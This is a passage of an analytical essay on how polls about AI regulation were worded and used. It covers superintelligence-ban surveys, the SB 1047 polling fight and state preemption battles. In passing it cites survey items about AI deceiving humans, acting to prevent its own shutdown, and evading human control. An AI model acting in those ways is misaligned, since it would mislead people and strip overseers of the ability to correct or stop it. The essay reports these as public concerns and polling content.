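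Some journalists reported the results more precisely than FLI had. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* separated the 30% who said "never" from the 34% who wanted confirmation first. It also disclosed that FLI is a donor to Transformer's publisher.

FLI's summary also reports a finding that campaigners might want to repeat, that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on whether they knew what AI can already do, and 72% of high scorers were not bought in to superhuman AI, compared with 49% of low scorers. But respondents earned credit for believing that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who think AI is dangerous were therefore more likely to score well, which accounts for some of the difference. Among people who described their knowledge as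 advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development.

The second is that extinction and the replacement of humans were among the top reasons not to build advanced AI. Extinction tied for first among six risks of superhuman AI, with 66% calling it a good reason not to proceed, but the lowest-rated risk still scored 61%. People rated each risk, so they could give all of them high marks. Later the same month, Trippenbach and colleagues made people choose between messages, and extinction came last. The two results are compatible, because someone can think extinction is an excellent reason not to build superhuman AI and still be more likely to sign a petition about jobs.

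### Whether the survey shaped the statement

Nothing on the public record shows that the survey shaped the text of the statement. FLI did not use it to compare alternative wordings, and neither FLI nor Bryson Gillette describes changing the wording because of the results. The survey report sorts people by whether they are "bought in", and the statement includes a demand for "buy-in". The survey may have influenced the statement, but FLI may equally have designed the survey to measure a condition it had already drafted. The dates favour the second explanation. The survey ended on 5 October, and FLI launched the statement within weeks with hundreds of signatories, who presumably had to see the text before signing.

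The press release lists the dangers of superintelligence in an order that Trippenbach and colleagues might have advised, beginning with economic displacement and ending with extinction. The resemblance is misleading, because they ran their test on 20 and 21 October, after FLI had published its survey and probably after it had collected most of the signatures. FLI clearly used its survey to show public support, but we can only guess whether it also used the survey to choose its wording.

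### Many promises in one question

FLI polled voters on the principles of its next major statement, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, before the text came out in March 2026. On 19 and 20 February, soon after launching a national advertising campaign, it surveyed 1,004 likely voters, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that voters chose between opposed statements on some questions and agreed or disagreed with a single principle on others.

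The headline result came from a forced choice between two visions of AI, which FLI's won by 80% to 10%. Its statement combined six promises:

- AI serves people and does not replace them.
- Humans stay in charge.
- Society prevents concentrations of power.
- Children and relationships have protection.
- Privacy rights are strong.
- Companies answer for the harm they cause.

The opposing statement was for fast progress without heavy rules, safety mainly through engineering and real-world testing, and success determined by the market. It did not mention new medicines, higher incomes or competition with China, which an AI company would surely have included in its own case.

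A package can win more support than its parts, because a voter who cared only about children would choose the first vision, and so would one who cared only about privacy. FLI also asked about some of the parts in separate pairs, and its side won by 77% to 11% on human control, 73% to 15% on children and relationships, 72% to 15% on company responsibility, and 69% to 16% on concentration of power. The package won more support than any of these parts, although its lead over human control is within the margin of error.

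A package of promises can attract many more people than agree with everything in it. Suppose a package has five promises, 70% of voters like each one, and voters who like one promise are no more or less likely to like another. If people choose the package whenever they like at least three of the promises, 84% will choose it, but only 17% (0.7⁵) will like all five. In practice, people who like one promise tend to like the others, so the gap is usually smaller. FLI's figures don't show how many people took its side in all four pairs, but the share can't be higher than the 69% who did so on concentration of power. The 80% is a fair measure of which vision people prefer, but a legislator can't treat it as support for any particular law.

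Bundling works on organisations too. The declaration's endorsers range from the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the US trade union federation, to the Congress of Christian Leaders. Project Liberty Institute endorsed the declaration's "animating vision" but noted that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work. Voters were also less enthusiastic about these two subjects, among others, than about the declaration as a whole.

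Even the separate questions combined more than one view. The one on children and relationships paired the view that AI should not replace family, friends, faith or community with the view that children deserve extra protection. A parent worried about chatbots might choose that side without objecting to a lonely adult having an AI companion. FLI describes the losing side in two ways, as letting AI act as tutor, coach or companion "if users want" and as letting it do so "without strict limits". The first description suggests personal freedom and the second suggests negligence, so the exact wording could easily have affected the result.

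The superintelligence question was agree-or-disagree rather than forced-choice. It asked voters whether the law should prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, which is almost the wording of the October statement. Voters agreed by 69% to 9%, the lowest agreement with any single principle that FLI reports. The highest was 85%, for the principle that humans should have the authority and ability to override AI systems. Because every principle had at least two-thirds support, the ranking is more useful to a campaigner than the percentages.

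In FLI's October 2025 survey, 67% of adults expected companies to develop superhuman AI, and only 23% thought that something would prevent it. These results suggest that FLI is wrong to conclude that industry claims of inevitability have not persuaded the public. People can oppose a technology and still expect it to arrive, so a campaign has to convince supporters that a ban could work as well as that it is desirable.

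The February poll came early enough to have changed the declaration, but FLI does not report that it did. The prohibition stayed in despite coming last in the poll, so there is no obvious sign of editing either. The breadth of the coalition may also explain the declaration's contents, since teachers, actors, churches and trade unions all had reasons to want their own concerns in the text, whatever the poll showed.

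### A ban against safeguards

AIPI's June 2026 survey seems at first to contradict FLI's results. In the survey, reported in *AI Toplines* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), voters compared three policies, two at a time. The first, a ban, would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems more powerful than today's, until research proved they would be safe. The second, safeguards, would require companies to take safety and security measures for their most advanced models, including measures to stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control. The third, no regulation, would place no new duties on developers and make users responsible for anything illegal they did with AI.

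Respondents preferred safeguards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to the ban by 66% to 21%. But they preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. A campaigner could quote the 63% result to argue that Americans want a ban, and an opponent could quote the 66% result to argue that they reject one.

The three results are consistent if most voters rank safeguards first, a ban second and no regulation last. If the same people answered both questions about the ban, at least 42 of the 63 percentage points for the ban over no regulation came from voters who did not choose it over safeguards. This supports AIPI's reading of the 63% as more a rejection of unregulated AI than a call for prohibition. Democrats favoured the ban over no regulation more strongly (73% to 11%) than Republicans did (56% to 24%), but voters in both parties preferred safeguards to a ban.

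Voters' second choice can still matter if Congress is likely to pass nothing, because the real choice is then close to one between a ban and no regulation, and most voters would take the ban. If Congress might pass binding safeguards, the same 63% result is weak evidence of what voters want it to do. FLI and AIPI each publicise a result that applies to one of these situations.

The surveys also asked about different bans, as the table shows.

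| Survey | What voters considered stopping | Alternative | For stopping it | For the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, October 2025 | Superhuman AI, permanently or until confirmed safe | Normal or rapid development | 64% | 16% |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | Superintelligence, until scientists agree on its safety and the public supports it | Disagree | 69% | 9% |
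| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Smarter-than-human AI, until companies can show control | Disagree | 82% | 8% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | All AI more powerful than today's, until proven safe | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | All AI more powerful than today's, until proven safe | Required safeguards | 21% | 66% |

AIPI's ban would stop next year's slightly better chatbots as well as superintelligence. Someone who wants those chatbots but fears superintelligence would reject that ban and still agree with FLI's statement. The 21% is therefore a poor estimate of support for prohibiting superintelligence. The 82% in the same survey shows how much the target and the alternative can change people's responses.

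Part of the disagreement is about the word "ban". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed FLI's statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Tegmark, in the same press release, said that experts want to ban superintelligence. A rule that nobody may build a machine until they can show it is safe fits both descriptions. A campaign can call it a prohibition to sound firm or a safety standard to sound reasonable. AIPI's results suggest the second would attract more people, but they don't prove it, because AIPI's two policies differed in content as well as in name. An inexpensive split-sample test that described the same rule as a prohibition to one group and a safety standard to the other would settle the matter.

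AIPI's question told voters that the safeguards would include preventing AI from evading human control, which they might not achieve in practice. Anyone who believes that companies can do this has little reason to want a ban as well. FLI's main argument for prohibition, according to its press release, is that experts do not know how to control superintelligence. AIPI's question leaves this dispute out, so it shows that voters prefer safeguards that work to a ban, but not what they would prefer if they thought the safeguards might fail. The question also leaves out the drawbacks of a ban, such as delays to useful medical research or the chance that China would carry on.

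AIPI says its central questions present regulation together with the counterargument, but in the published wording, the three comparisons above describe each policy without giving any arguments against it. Other questions in the survey did give both sides' arguments, and support for their proposals ranged from 55% for shared international safety standards to 71% for compulsory safety tests before release. Agreement was higher, at 82% to 86%, for the three statements that voters were simply asked to agree or disagree with. The proposals were different, so the arguments may not explain the whole gap, but a campaign should expect to lose some support once its opponents start to speak.

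### The local data centre

AIPI found the same pattern with local data centres, where support for a ban fell from 57% to 38% when a second question included safeguards as an option. On that question, 47% preferred to allow the data centre and 15% were not sure.

AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* states this more strongly, saying that the data centre draws "majority support once safety guardrails are attached", but 47% is not a majority. It adds that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept a data centre with safeguards. Those figures come from a question that offered only a data centre with safeguards or one without, so people who wanted neither could not say so. When voters could choose a ban instead, Democrats split 44% to 44%, and Republicans favoured the data centre by 54% to 29%.

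The safeguards were also bundled together, and could include safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules, protection against extreme risks, and help for workers such as retraining. A resident might accept the data centre because of the help for workers or because of the rules on dangerous AI, and the survey result doesn't show which. None of the safeguards covered water, electricity or noise, which are common reasons for opposing a data centre, so a town that supported the package in a survey might still oppose the actual building.

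### From a letter to a bill

The demand for a ban reached Congress in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported the unveiling on 23 September, when the plan included a new federal agency to oversee advanced AI.

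Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* goes further than the text that voters had supported in FLI's polls. The Statement on Superintelligence would lift its prohibition once the two conditions were met, and 69% of voters had agreed with a version of that. Only 30% of adults in the 2025 survey thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. The bill also defines superintelligence more broadly, to include AI that merely matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That resembles what FLI's survey called expert-level AI, which 17% wanted never to exist.

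Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), published a week after the announcement, reported a poll finding that 68% of US voters backed the bill. Some of those voters may have wanted its pause on advanced AI but not its permanent ban on superintelligence. The poll shows that the combination is popular, but it gives no separate figure for the ban, the newer and more contested demand.

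An independent survey in the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, suggested that the public held milder views. Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. AIPI's survey had a similar result, with voters worried enough to reject unregulated AI but preferring rules to a halt.

At the end of September, Bryson Gillette again asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence, which it defined as AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building it and that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The 58% is lower than the 64% of a year earlier, but this doesn't show that opposition fell, because the surveys differed. The 64% came from a survey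 of all adults and included people who would accept the technology once it was safe, while the later survey asked registered voters about companies building it. Distrust of the companies may have raised the 58%, and the lack of a "not until it is safe" answer may have lowered it.

Mousicos suggests that these fears could affect the midterm elections. The survey shows which side voters take, but a candidate would also need to know how many would change their vote over the issue.

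## Polls in the fights over SB 1047 and state AI laws

A legislator facing a vote on an AI bill worries, much as a candidate does, about whether voters will reward the choice, punish it or fail to notice. Campaigners commission polls to show that voters will reward the choice they want. If a bill looks popular, a nervous legislator can vote for it against the wishes of a powerful industry and cite the poll when someone complains. Political staff call this "cover", and an opponent's poll can provide it just as well for a vote against the bill.

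In *Poll*, an August 2024 press release, the AI Policy Institute openly describes its mission as channelling how Americans feel about AI to "pressure lawmakers to take action". It also admits that AI was less salient than other political issues, which limits how much pressure a poll can apply.

A poll's sponsor picks the pollster and decides how to describe the bill, usually in a few sentences, to people who have mostly never heard of it. The sponsor also chooses when to publish, ideally just before a vote. Journalists and allies then repeat the result, and they tend to drop the description and keep only a percentage and the bill's name. All of this happened with California's SB 1047, on which both sides had polls.

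According to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), SB 1047 would have applied to AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess these models for catastrophic risks, publish safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down and submit to yearly audits. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

### Four descriptions of one bill

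According to The American Prospect, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored SB 1047, commissioned the earliest of these polls. (In California, outside organisations that promote a bill can be its sponsors.) David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) reports 77% support for a proposal that would require companies building the most powerful new systems "to test for safety risks before releasing them". If tests showed that a system could cause a catastrophe, for example by knocking out the power grid or helping someone make biological weapons, the company would have to add reasonable safeguards. If it didn't, the state's attorney general might hold it accountable. The description gave no argument against the proposal and left out its costs and the new state office it would create. After voters heard more about the core provisions, support rose to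 82%.

The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), conducted in July, described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable if their models "cause catastrophic harm and they did not take appropriate precautions". Respondents read supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, then opponents' arguments that supporters were "fear mongering" and that the law would create red tape, push companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest. Support was 59% and opposition 20%, with 22% unsure.

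The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll with the opposite result. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported 28% support and 46% opposition in a survey by Bold Decision. The survey question began with "a new California state regulatory agency" that would decide how companies could develop AI. It then included a warning that "small startup companies" might face fines of tens of millions of dollars if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". The only argument that followed was that burdensome rules might drive investment and jobs away. The question did not mention testing, safety or catastrophe.

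The fourth poll came out in September, when the bill was on Newsom's desk. YouGov ran it for Economic Security Project Action, another co-sponsor, whose *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported that 80% of registered voters across the country wanted Newsom to sign. The release did not include the question, so readers could not tell what those voters had been told about the bill. Most of them also lived outside California and could vote for or against Newsom only if he ran for national office.

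| Poll | Connection to the bill | Dates in 2024 | Sample | What respondents read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | Paid for by a co-sponsor | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | Safety tests, catastrophic harms and safeguards; no opposing case | 77% support |
| AI Policy Institute | Favours regulation | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | Tests and liability, then arguments from both sides | 59% support, 20% oppose |
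| Bold Decision | Promoted by an opponent | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | New agency, fines on startups and lost jobs; no supporting case | 28% support, 46% oppose |
| YouGov | Paid for by a co-sponsor | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered US voters | Not published | 80% want it signed |

### Which words made the difference

None of the pollsters reported a split-sample test of these descriptions, so the exact effect of each phrase is unknown. Dislike of a new state agency is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because AIPI asked separately about the Frontier Model Division, the oversight office in the original bill, and 53% supported it while 13% opposed it. The threat of companies leaving California is also unlikely to explain much, because AIPI's main question included that threat and respondents still supported the bill by nearly three to one.

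The remaining problems with Bold Decision's question are that it mentioned fines on small startups and didn't explain why anyone had proposed the bill. The Chamber told The American Prospect that the wording came from the bill's text on penalties. The question may have given the size of the fines accurately, but very few small startups spend $100 million training a model, and the bill didn't apply to those that spent less.

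The previous question in the survey probably made things worse. In it, respondents read that experts thought AI could create up to 11 million new jobs in California within five years, an extraordinary increase for a state that had about 18 million at the time. Voters had this forecast fresh in their minds when they read that SB 1047 could drive jobs away.

Part of the description also went out of date. The bill still included the Frontier Model Division when Bold Decision ran the survey, but State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, removed the division on 15 August. The Chamber was still publicising the result later that month, just before the final votes in the Assembly.

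The Binder figure has the opposite weakness. The survey presented no opposing case and mentioned no costs, so 77% is closer to a ceiling for the bill's support than an estimate of it. In that survey, 82% of Black voters supported the bill after hearing about its provisions. In the AI Policy Institute's July survey (2024), 43% of Black voters supported it and 36% were unsure. Subgroups like these are small and the two firms recruited people differently, but a gap that wide suggests that many voters had no fixed view of the bill.

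Wiener called the Bold Decision question a "push poll" and said, "It describes a made-up bill no one is authoring." The poll was a real survey with a slanted question, whereas a true push poll is a campaign message disguised as a survey and delivered to as many people as possible, with little interest in the answers. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told The American Prospect that Bold Decision's question was badly biased. The strategist thought AIPI's was much fairer, though people could argue about which arguments it should have included.

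The Chamber got its result into Politico's California newsletter before publishing the full survey, and released the rest later that day. By then the magazine's reporter had obtained the survey's wording, so supporters could criticize the wording itself. Without it, they could only have responded to the Chamber's numbers with their own.

Supporters of SB 1047 also cited poll results without the question wording. *Governor Newsom*, a petition on Change.org, said that 77% of California voters backed the bill. The Binder survey had measured support for a short proposal that left out much of the bill, including the audits and the duties on cloud providers. Economic Security Project Action's release also presented support for that proposal as support for the bill.

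### The poll against Anthropic's amendments

Anthropic would have had to comply with SB 1047. In a letter to the Assembly on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. It wanted companies to decide what went into their own safety plans, and the state to rely mainly on liability after a catastrophe. It also asked the state to drop the Frontier Model Division, narrow the protections for whistleblowers and let companies redact the plans they published.

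AIPI polled 1,000 California voters on several of these requested changes on 4 and 5 August. It found that 65% supported the bill as it stood and 25% opposed it, and that a majority opposed each change. Daniel Colson, AIPI's executive director, called this an "undeniable public mandate" for the version that technology companies had not altered. Wiener amended the bill ten days after the poll. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, describes the amendments.

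| Question in AIPI's poll | For the stronger rule | For the weaker rule | After 15 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce safety standards before any harm occurs | 69% | 17% | Civil penalties only for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat |
| Protect whistleblowers broadly, including contractors | 69% | 17% | Contractors no longer need their own reporting programmes |
| Keep the Frontier Model Division | 56% | 16% | Removed, with its main duties moved to an existing agency |
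| Forbid redactions in published safety plans | 51% | 25% | Redactions allowed for public safety or confidential information |

Popularity was a poor guide to which provisions survived. Anthropic had also asked legislators to delete a rule requiring cloud companies to check who was buying large amounts of computing power. In AIPI's July survey, 59% supported a rule of this kind, a smaller share than supported enforcement before harm in the August poll. Legislators nevertheless kept the cloud rule and reduced the enforcement powers.

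AIPI's questions also simplified what Anthropic had asked for. The poll described Anthropic's framework as holding companies liable only after a catastrophe, but the letter would have let the state act earlier against a company that failed to publish or follow a safety plan, lied about it or posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. A voter who rejected the framework as the poll described it might have accepted the actual proposal. Similarly, the redaction question didn't let voters weigh the redactions against the added public disclosure. According to Calvin, the earlier bill had developers send full plans to the new division, while the amendments had them publish redacted copies and give the attorney general access to the originals.

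By 21 August, Anthropic considered the bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original" and told Newsom that its benefits likely outweighed its costs. It still objected to several provisions, including the cloud rule and the short deadline for reporting incidents. Even this cautious approval from a company that the law would regulate may have helped Wiener more than the majorities in AIPI's poll, because a wavering legislator could answer the claim that no AI company could live with the bill by citing Anthropic, but not by citing a survey of voters.

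### A question written by both sides

Opponents dismissed the favourable polls because the bill's supporters had run or paid for them. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) responded by writing a survey with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill and a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* describes Ball in its headline as an economist opposed to the bill. The survey polled 1,018 likely California voters on 13 and 14 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points.

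The main question listed the bill's requirements, including audits, and mentioned "a new state board to regulate these AI models" and lawsuits by the attorney general. It gave the opposing case first, saying that the bill could concentrate power within the AI industry and harm open-source AI, which opponents considered essential for competition and even for safety research. The supporting case again relied on cyberattacks and biological weapons. Respondents favoured the bill by 62% to 25%, with majority support among Democrats (68%), independents (58%) and Republicans (53%).

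This answers the simplest objection to AIPI's earlier polls, that supporters had a majority only because they wrote the question. The order of the arguments is also an unlikely explanation, because the bill won comfortably both in July, when opponents' arguments came last, and in September, when supporters' did.

Writing the questions jointly doesn't guarantee that voters heard the arguments most likely to change their minds. Ball's points about open-source AI matter a great deal to people who follow AI policy, but a voter with no opinion might worry more about jobs. A business group would probably have chosen different arguments, as the Chamber did. Agreeing on a question also doesn't make people care about the answer. Many respondents were probably thinking about SB 1047 for the first time, and those who supported it may have forgotten it by the next day.

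Other questions in the same survey show how support might shrink in a real campaign. When voters weighed a fuller set of arguments, 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. When they also learned who was on each side, those figures were 48% and 33%. The supporters named included Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton and a large trade union, and the critics included Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic former House speaker.

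Nearly all of that last drop in agreement with supporters came from Democrats and independents. Once the names appeared, agreement fell from 61% to 50% among Democrats but went from 46% to 47% among Republicans. The arguments also changed a little between the two questions, so the names may not account for all of the drop. Still, the version with names was probably the survey's most realistic test for Newsom, a Democrat deciding on a bill that Pelosi had publicly opposed.

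Voters' support for California acting also depended on the alternative they were offered, much as support for a ban did in AIPI's June 2026 survey. In July 2024, 57% said the state should lead on regulating AI, and 16% said it should avoid harsh rules. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did nothing, and 34% wanted only the federal government to regulate. When Bold Decision asked which level of government was best placed to set the policy, 51% said federal and 25% said state. These answers are consistent if many people would prefer a federal law but would accept a Californian one.

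After the veto, The Guardian published an article saying that majorities for the bill had risen over time. Support did rise across AIPI's first three polls, from 59% in July to 65% in early August and 70% later in August, but it was 62% in the joint poll that followed. Even the early rise may not reflect growing approval. Between July and early August, opposition also rose, from 20% to 25%, while the undecided share fell from 22% to about 10%. Support for nearly every individual provision rose by nine or ten points. A change in how AIPI ran the survey could produce that pattern more easily than a month of public debate over a state bill.

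### The votes and the veto

AIPI's July survey had also asked what matters most to a legislator, whether supporting SB 1047 would gain or lose votes. If their representative supported the bill, 38% of respondents said they would be more likely to vote for that person, 16% said less likely and 47% said it would make no difference. The split between more and less likely was 47% to 11% among Democrats, which would help a Democratic legislator defend supporting the bill, but 30% to 25% among Republicans, too close for a Republican legislator to rely on. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because respondents had just answered a dozen questions about one bill and would consider many other things at an election.

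Support also fell when respondents were asked what officials should do about the bill. While 59% supported the bill, only 52% thought Newsom should sign it and 47% thought their representatives should vote for it. Most of the drop came from more people being unsure, and few switched to opposition.

The Future of Life Institute publicised the July results two weeks after the survey. In *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024), the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said the data confirmed how little the industry's campaign against the bill had achieved. One survey can't show that, because it doesn't measure what support would have been without the campaign.

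The clearest evidence of a lawmaker using the polls comes from the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener. After the Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15, his office's announcement, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, quoted Calvin's claim that most Californians supported the bill but did not mention polling. After the Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 9, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* was largely the same but added that polls had repeatedly shown "overwhelming, bipartisan support", with tech workers even more favourable than the general public. Only Newsom's decision remained, so the new sentence was probably meant for him.

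Describing bipartisan support as "overwhelming" was generous, since Republicans favoured the bill by only 44% to 33% in AIPI's July survey. The claim about tech workers rested on 64% support among them, against 59% overall. Chance could easily explain a five-point gap in a subgroup of a 1,000-person survey. Wiener had used a similar tactic well before the AI debate, when his office's *New Statewide Poll Shows Two-Thirds Support for SB 50* promoted a housing bill.

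None of this persuaded Newsom. Fortune (2024) reported that he found the bill too broad, because it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, and that he preferred rules for AI in high-risk settings. The main questions in the Californian polls were about whether voters wanted safety rules for powerful AI, so they did not test that objection. Newsom could agree that voters wanted such rules and still oppose this bill.

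The Guardian blamed the veto on industry lobbying and suspected that Pelosi's statement was decisive. That is hard to prove, but the incentives are clear enough. Companies and investors knew exactly how Newsom had decided and had strong reasons to remember it, while few voters, by AIPI's own account, treated AI as a priority.

### The attempt to block state laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Advocates who had used polls to promote a new law now used them to defend existing ones. A week after the vote, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reported that 59% of 1,022 voters opposed the provision. The non-profit, which works on children and technology, ran the survey with Echelon Insights, a firm co-founded by the Republican pollster Kristen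 Soltis Anderson. This was a sensible choice because Republicans controlled the Senate.

The survey also included a question designed with vote-counting senators in mind. In response, 52% of voters said the AI provision made them less likely to support the whole budget bill, and 15% said it made them more likely. Republicans opposed the provision by 50% to 31%.

Some of the other results are more useful as campaign messages than as measures of opinion. The release highlighted 81% agreement with a statement that called AI exciting but risky and ended, "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". This wording made disagreement sound like support for inaction. On another question, 70% said Congress should not block state rules because doing so could weaken protections for children online, so the question included a reason to agree.

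The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, asked a much plainer question in June. Its scholars had criticised the ban, but respondents read only that Congress might "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". The institute's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports that 55% of 763 people who had voted in 2024 opposed the ban, 18% favoured it and 27% were unsure. Trump voters opposed it by more than 20 points.

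The four-point gap between 59% and 55% could be due to chance. The emphasis on children may have given Common Sense Media better quotations, but there is little sign that it produced the majority. Both polls left out much of the case for the ban. Its supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow the country down in its competition with China, and that a national law would eventually replace them. Voters who heard those arguments might have been less opposed.

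Others soon repeated the institute's result. PYMNTS, a payments trade publication, cited the three-to-one margin while the Senate was still debating the ban. It also cited objections from state officials, including some in Republican-run states, and a petition with more than 60,000 signatures.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on the night of 30 June to remove the provision. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, told News From The States that the vote reflected how unpopular unregulated AI was among voters and legislators. The senators who led the effort gave other reasons. The Senate Commerce Committee's statement about Maria Cantwell's work against the ban, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, credits 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and groups from both left and right, and does not mention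 a poll.

Two weeks earlier, Cantwell and her Republican ally Marsha Blackburn had also made their case without polls. The transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025) shows that they relied on laws the ban would block. Cantwell described constituents who had lost money to a fraudster posing as the actor Kevin Costner. Blackburn defended Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. The attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington mentioned harm to children, but also rents, food prices and election deepfakes. Common Sense Media had published its poll three weeks before the event, but nothing in the transcript suggests the speakers took their wording from it.

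Senators may have seen the polls in private, and the ban's unpopularity among Trump voters would have reassured Republicans who already disliked it. But governors and attorneys general had a direct stake in keeping their own laws, and they could speak to senators from their states as allies. SB 1047's supporters had no equivalent group inside government.

### California and New York pass narrower laws

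Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto. Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as a way to build public trust while encouraging innovation. The law concentrates on transparency about safety practices, which Anthropic had listed first among its essentials for regulation in August 2024. The announcement fits earlier findings about trust from polls such as the 2024 Binder survey, in which 66% of voters did not trust technology companies to focus enough on safety. But "public trust" is a common phrase in politics, so its use is not evidence that Newsom's staff took it from a survey.

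New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act polled better than SB 1047. Matthew Shelter of Beacon Research (2025) reported in *New Poll: 84% of New Yorkers Support RAISE Act* that only 8% opposed it. Shelter told the state's leaders that the result was both a mandate and "a political opportunity". Governor Kathy Hochul's approval was also surging, according to the headline. Supporters later cited the 84% figure when they asked Hochul to sign the bill.

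Shelter described the act as requiring companies to test for catastrophic risks, such as disruption to the power grid, before releasing their products. A year earlier, David Binder Research had described SB 1047 in nearly the same terms, also using a power grid as an example. New York's advocates may have borrowed a description that had done well in California, or they may have arrived at it independently, because the two bills were similar and a failing power grid is an obvious example of a catastrophe.

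The legislature passed the act, and Hochul then proposed replacing its text with wording almost identical to SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Lobbyists for technology companies had argued that state laws should match so that the industry knew what to expect. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that the bill's sponsors won some concessions, including stronger requirements for reporting serious safety incidents. Hochul agreed to sign the result in December.

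This shows a weakness, for advocates, of describing a bill in broad, popular terms, because a governor can cite the same public support when signing a weaker version. A New Yorker who wanted large AI companies to guard against disaster would probably have approved of either version of the RAISE Act. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) still called the outcome "nation-leading". To defend the stronger text, advocates would have needed a poll comparing the two versions. AIPI had tried something similar in August 2024, but Wiener still amended SB 1047.

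### The defence bill, the White House and Utah

Supporters of federal preemption kept trying after the Senate vote, and each attempt brought new polls. In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz proposed letting AI companies bypass some federal rules, and the campaign group Demand Progress responded with a survey of 1,700 registered voters. Its *Instead of Listening to Americans, Ted Cruz and Big Tech Want to* (2025) also cited polls by Gallup, the Pew Research Center and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, which made it harder to dismiss the group's own survey as biased. But those polls covered broader subjects, such as whether the government should put safety first, so they didn't measure opposition to Cruz's proposal.

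In November, Republican leaders in the House considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill. The Institute for Family Studies and YouGov asked voters about a provision in "a military spending bill" that would stop states from regulating AI. The institute's *Poll* found 57% opposed and 19% in favour. The institute announced the result in *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) on 21 November, while Congress was still deciding.

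The mention of military spending seems to have made little difference, because the June question did not mention a budget bill or any other legislation that might carry the measure, and it found 55% opposed and 18% in favour. The mention could have helped the institute's side, since many people dislike unrelated measures being attached to a defence bill. Opinion had also barely moved in five months of argument.

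Congress left the provision out of the defence bill, but President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December. The order did not need votes in Congress, so polls showing legislators that preemption was unpopular could do less to stop it. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), which had polled on preemption three times the year before, ran another survey in January. The debate then returned to state legislatures, where members could still vote on the issue.

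According to the Institute for Family Studies, the White House had promised to leave states' child-safety rules alone. An early test came in Utah, where HB 286 would have required leading AI companies to publish plans for reducing harm to children and the wider public. The White House sent the state's Republican lawmakers a one-sentence memo calling the bill "unfixable". Within about a week, the institute published data on Utah voters' views on regulating AI.

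The data came from a national poll of 6,200 voters, more than 500 of them in Utah. Utah has about 1% of the US population, so a proportionate sample would have included around 60 people from the state, too few to be useful. The institute must have recruited extra respondents there, which let it show Republican legislators what their own voters thought when the White House told them to drop the bill.

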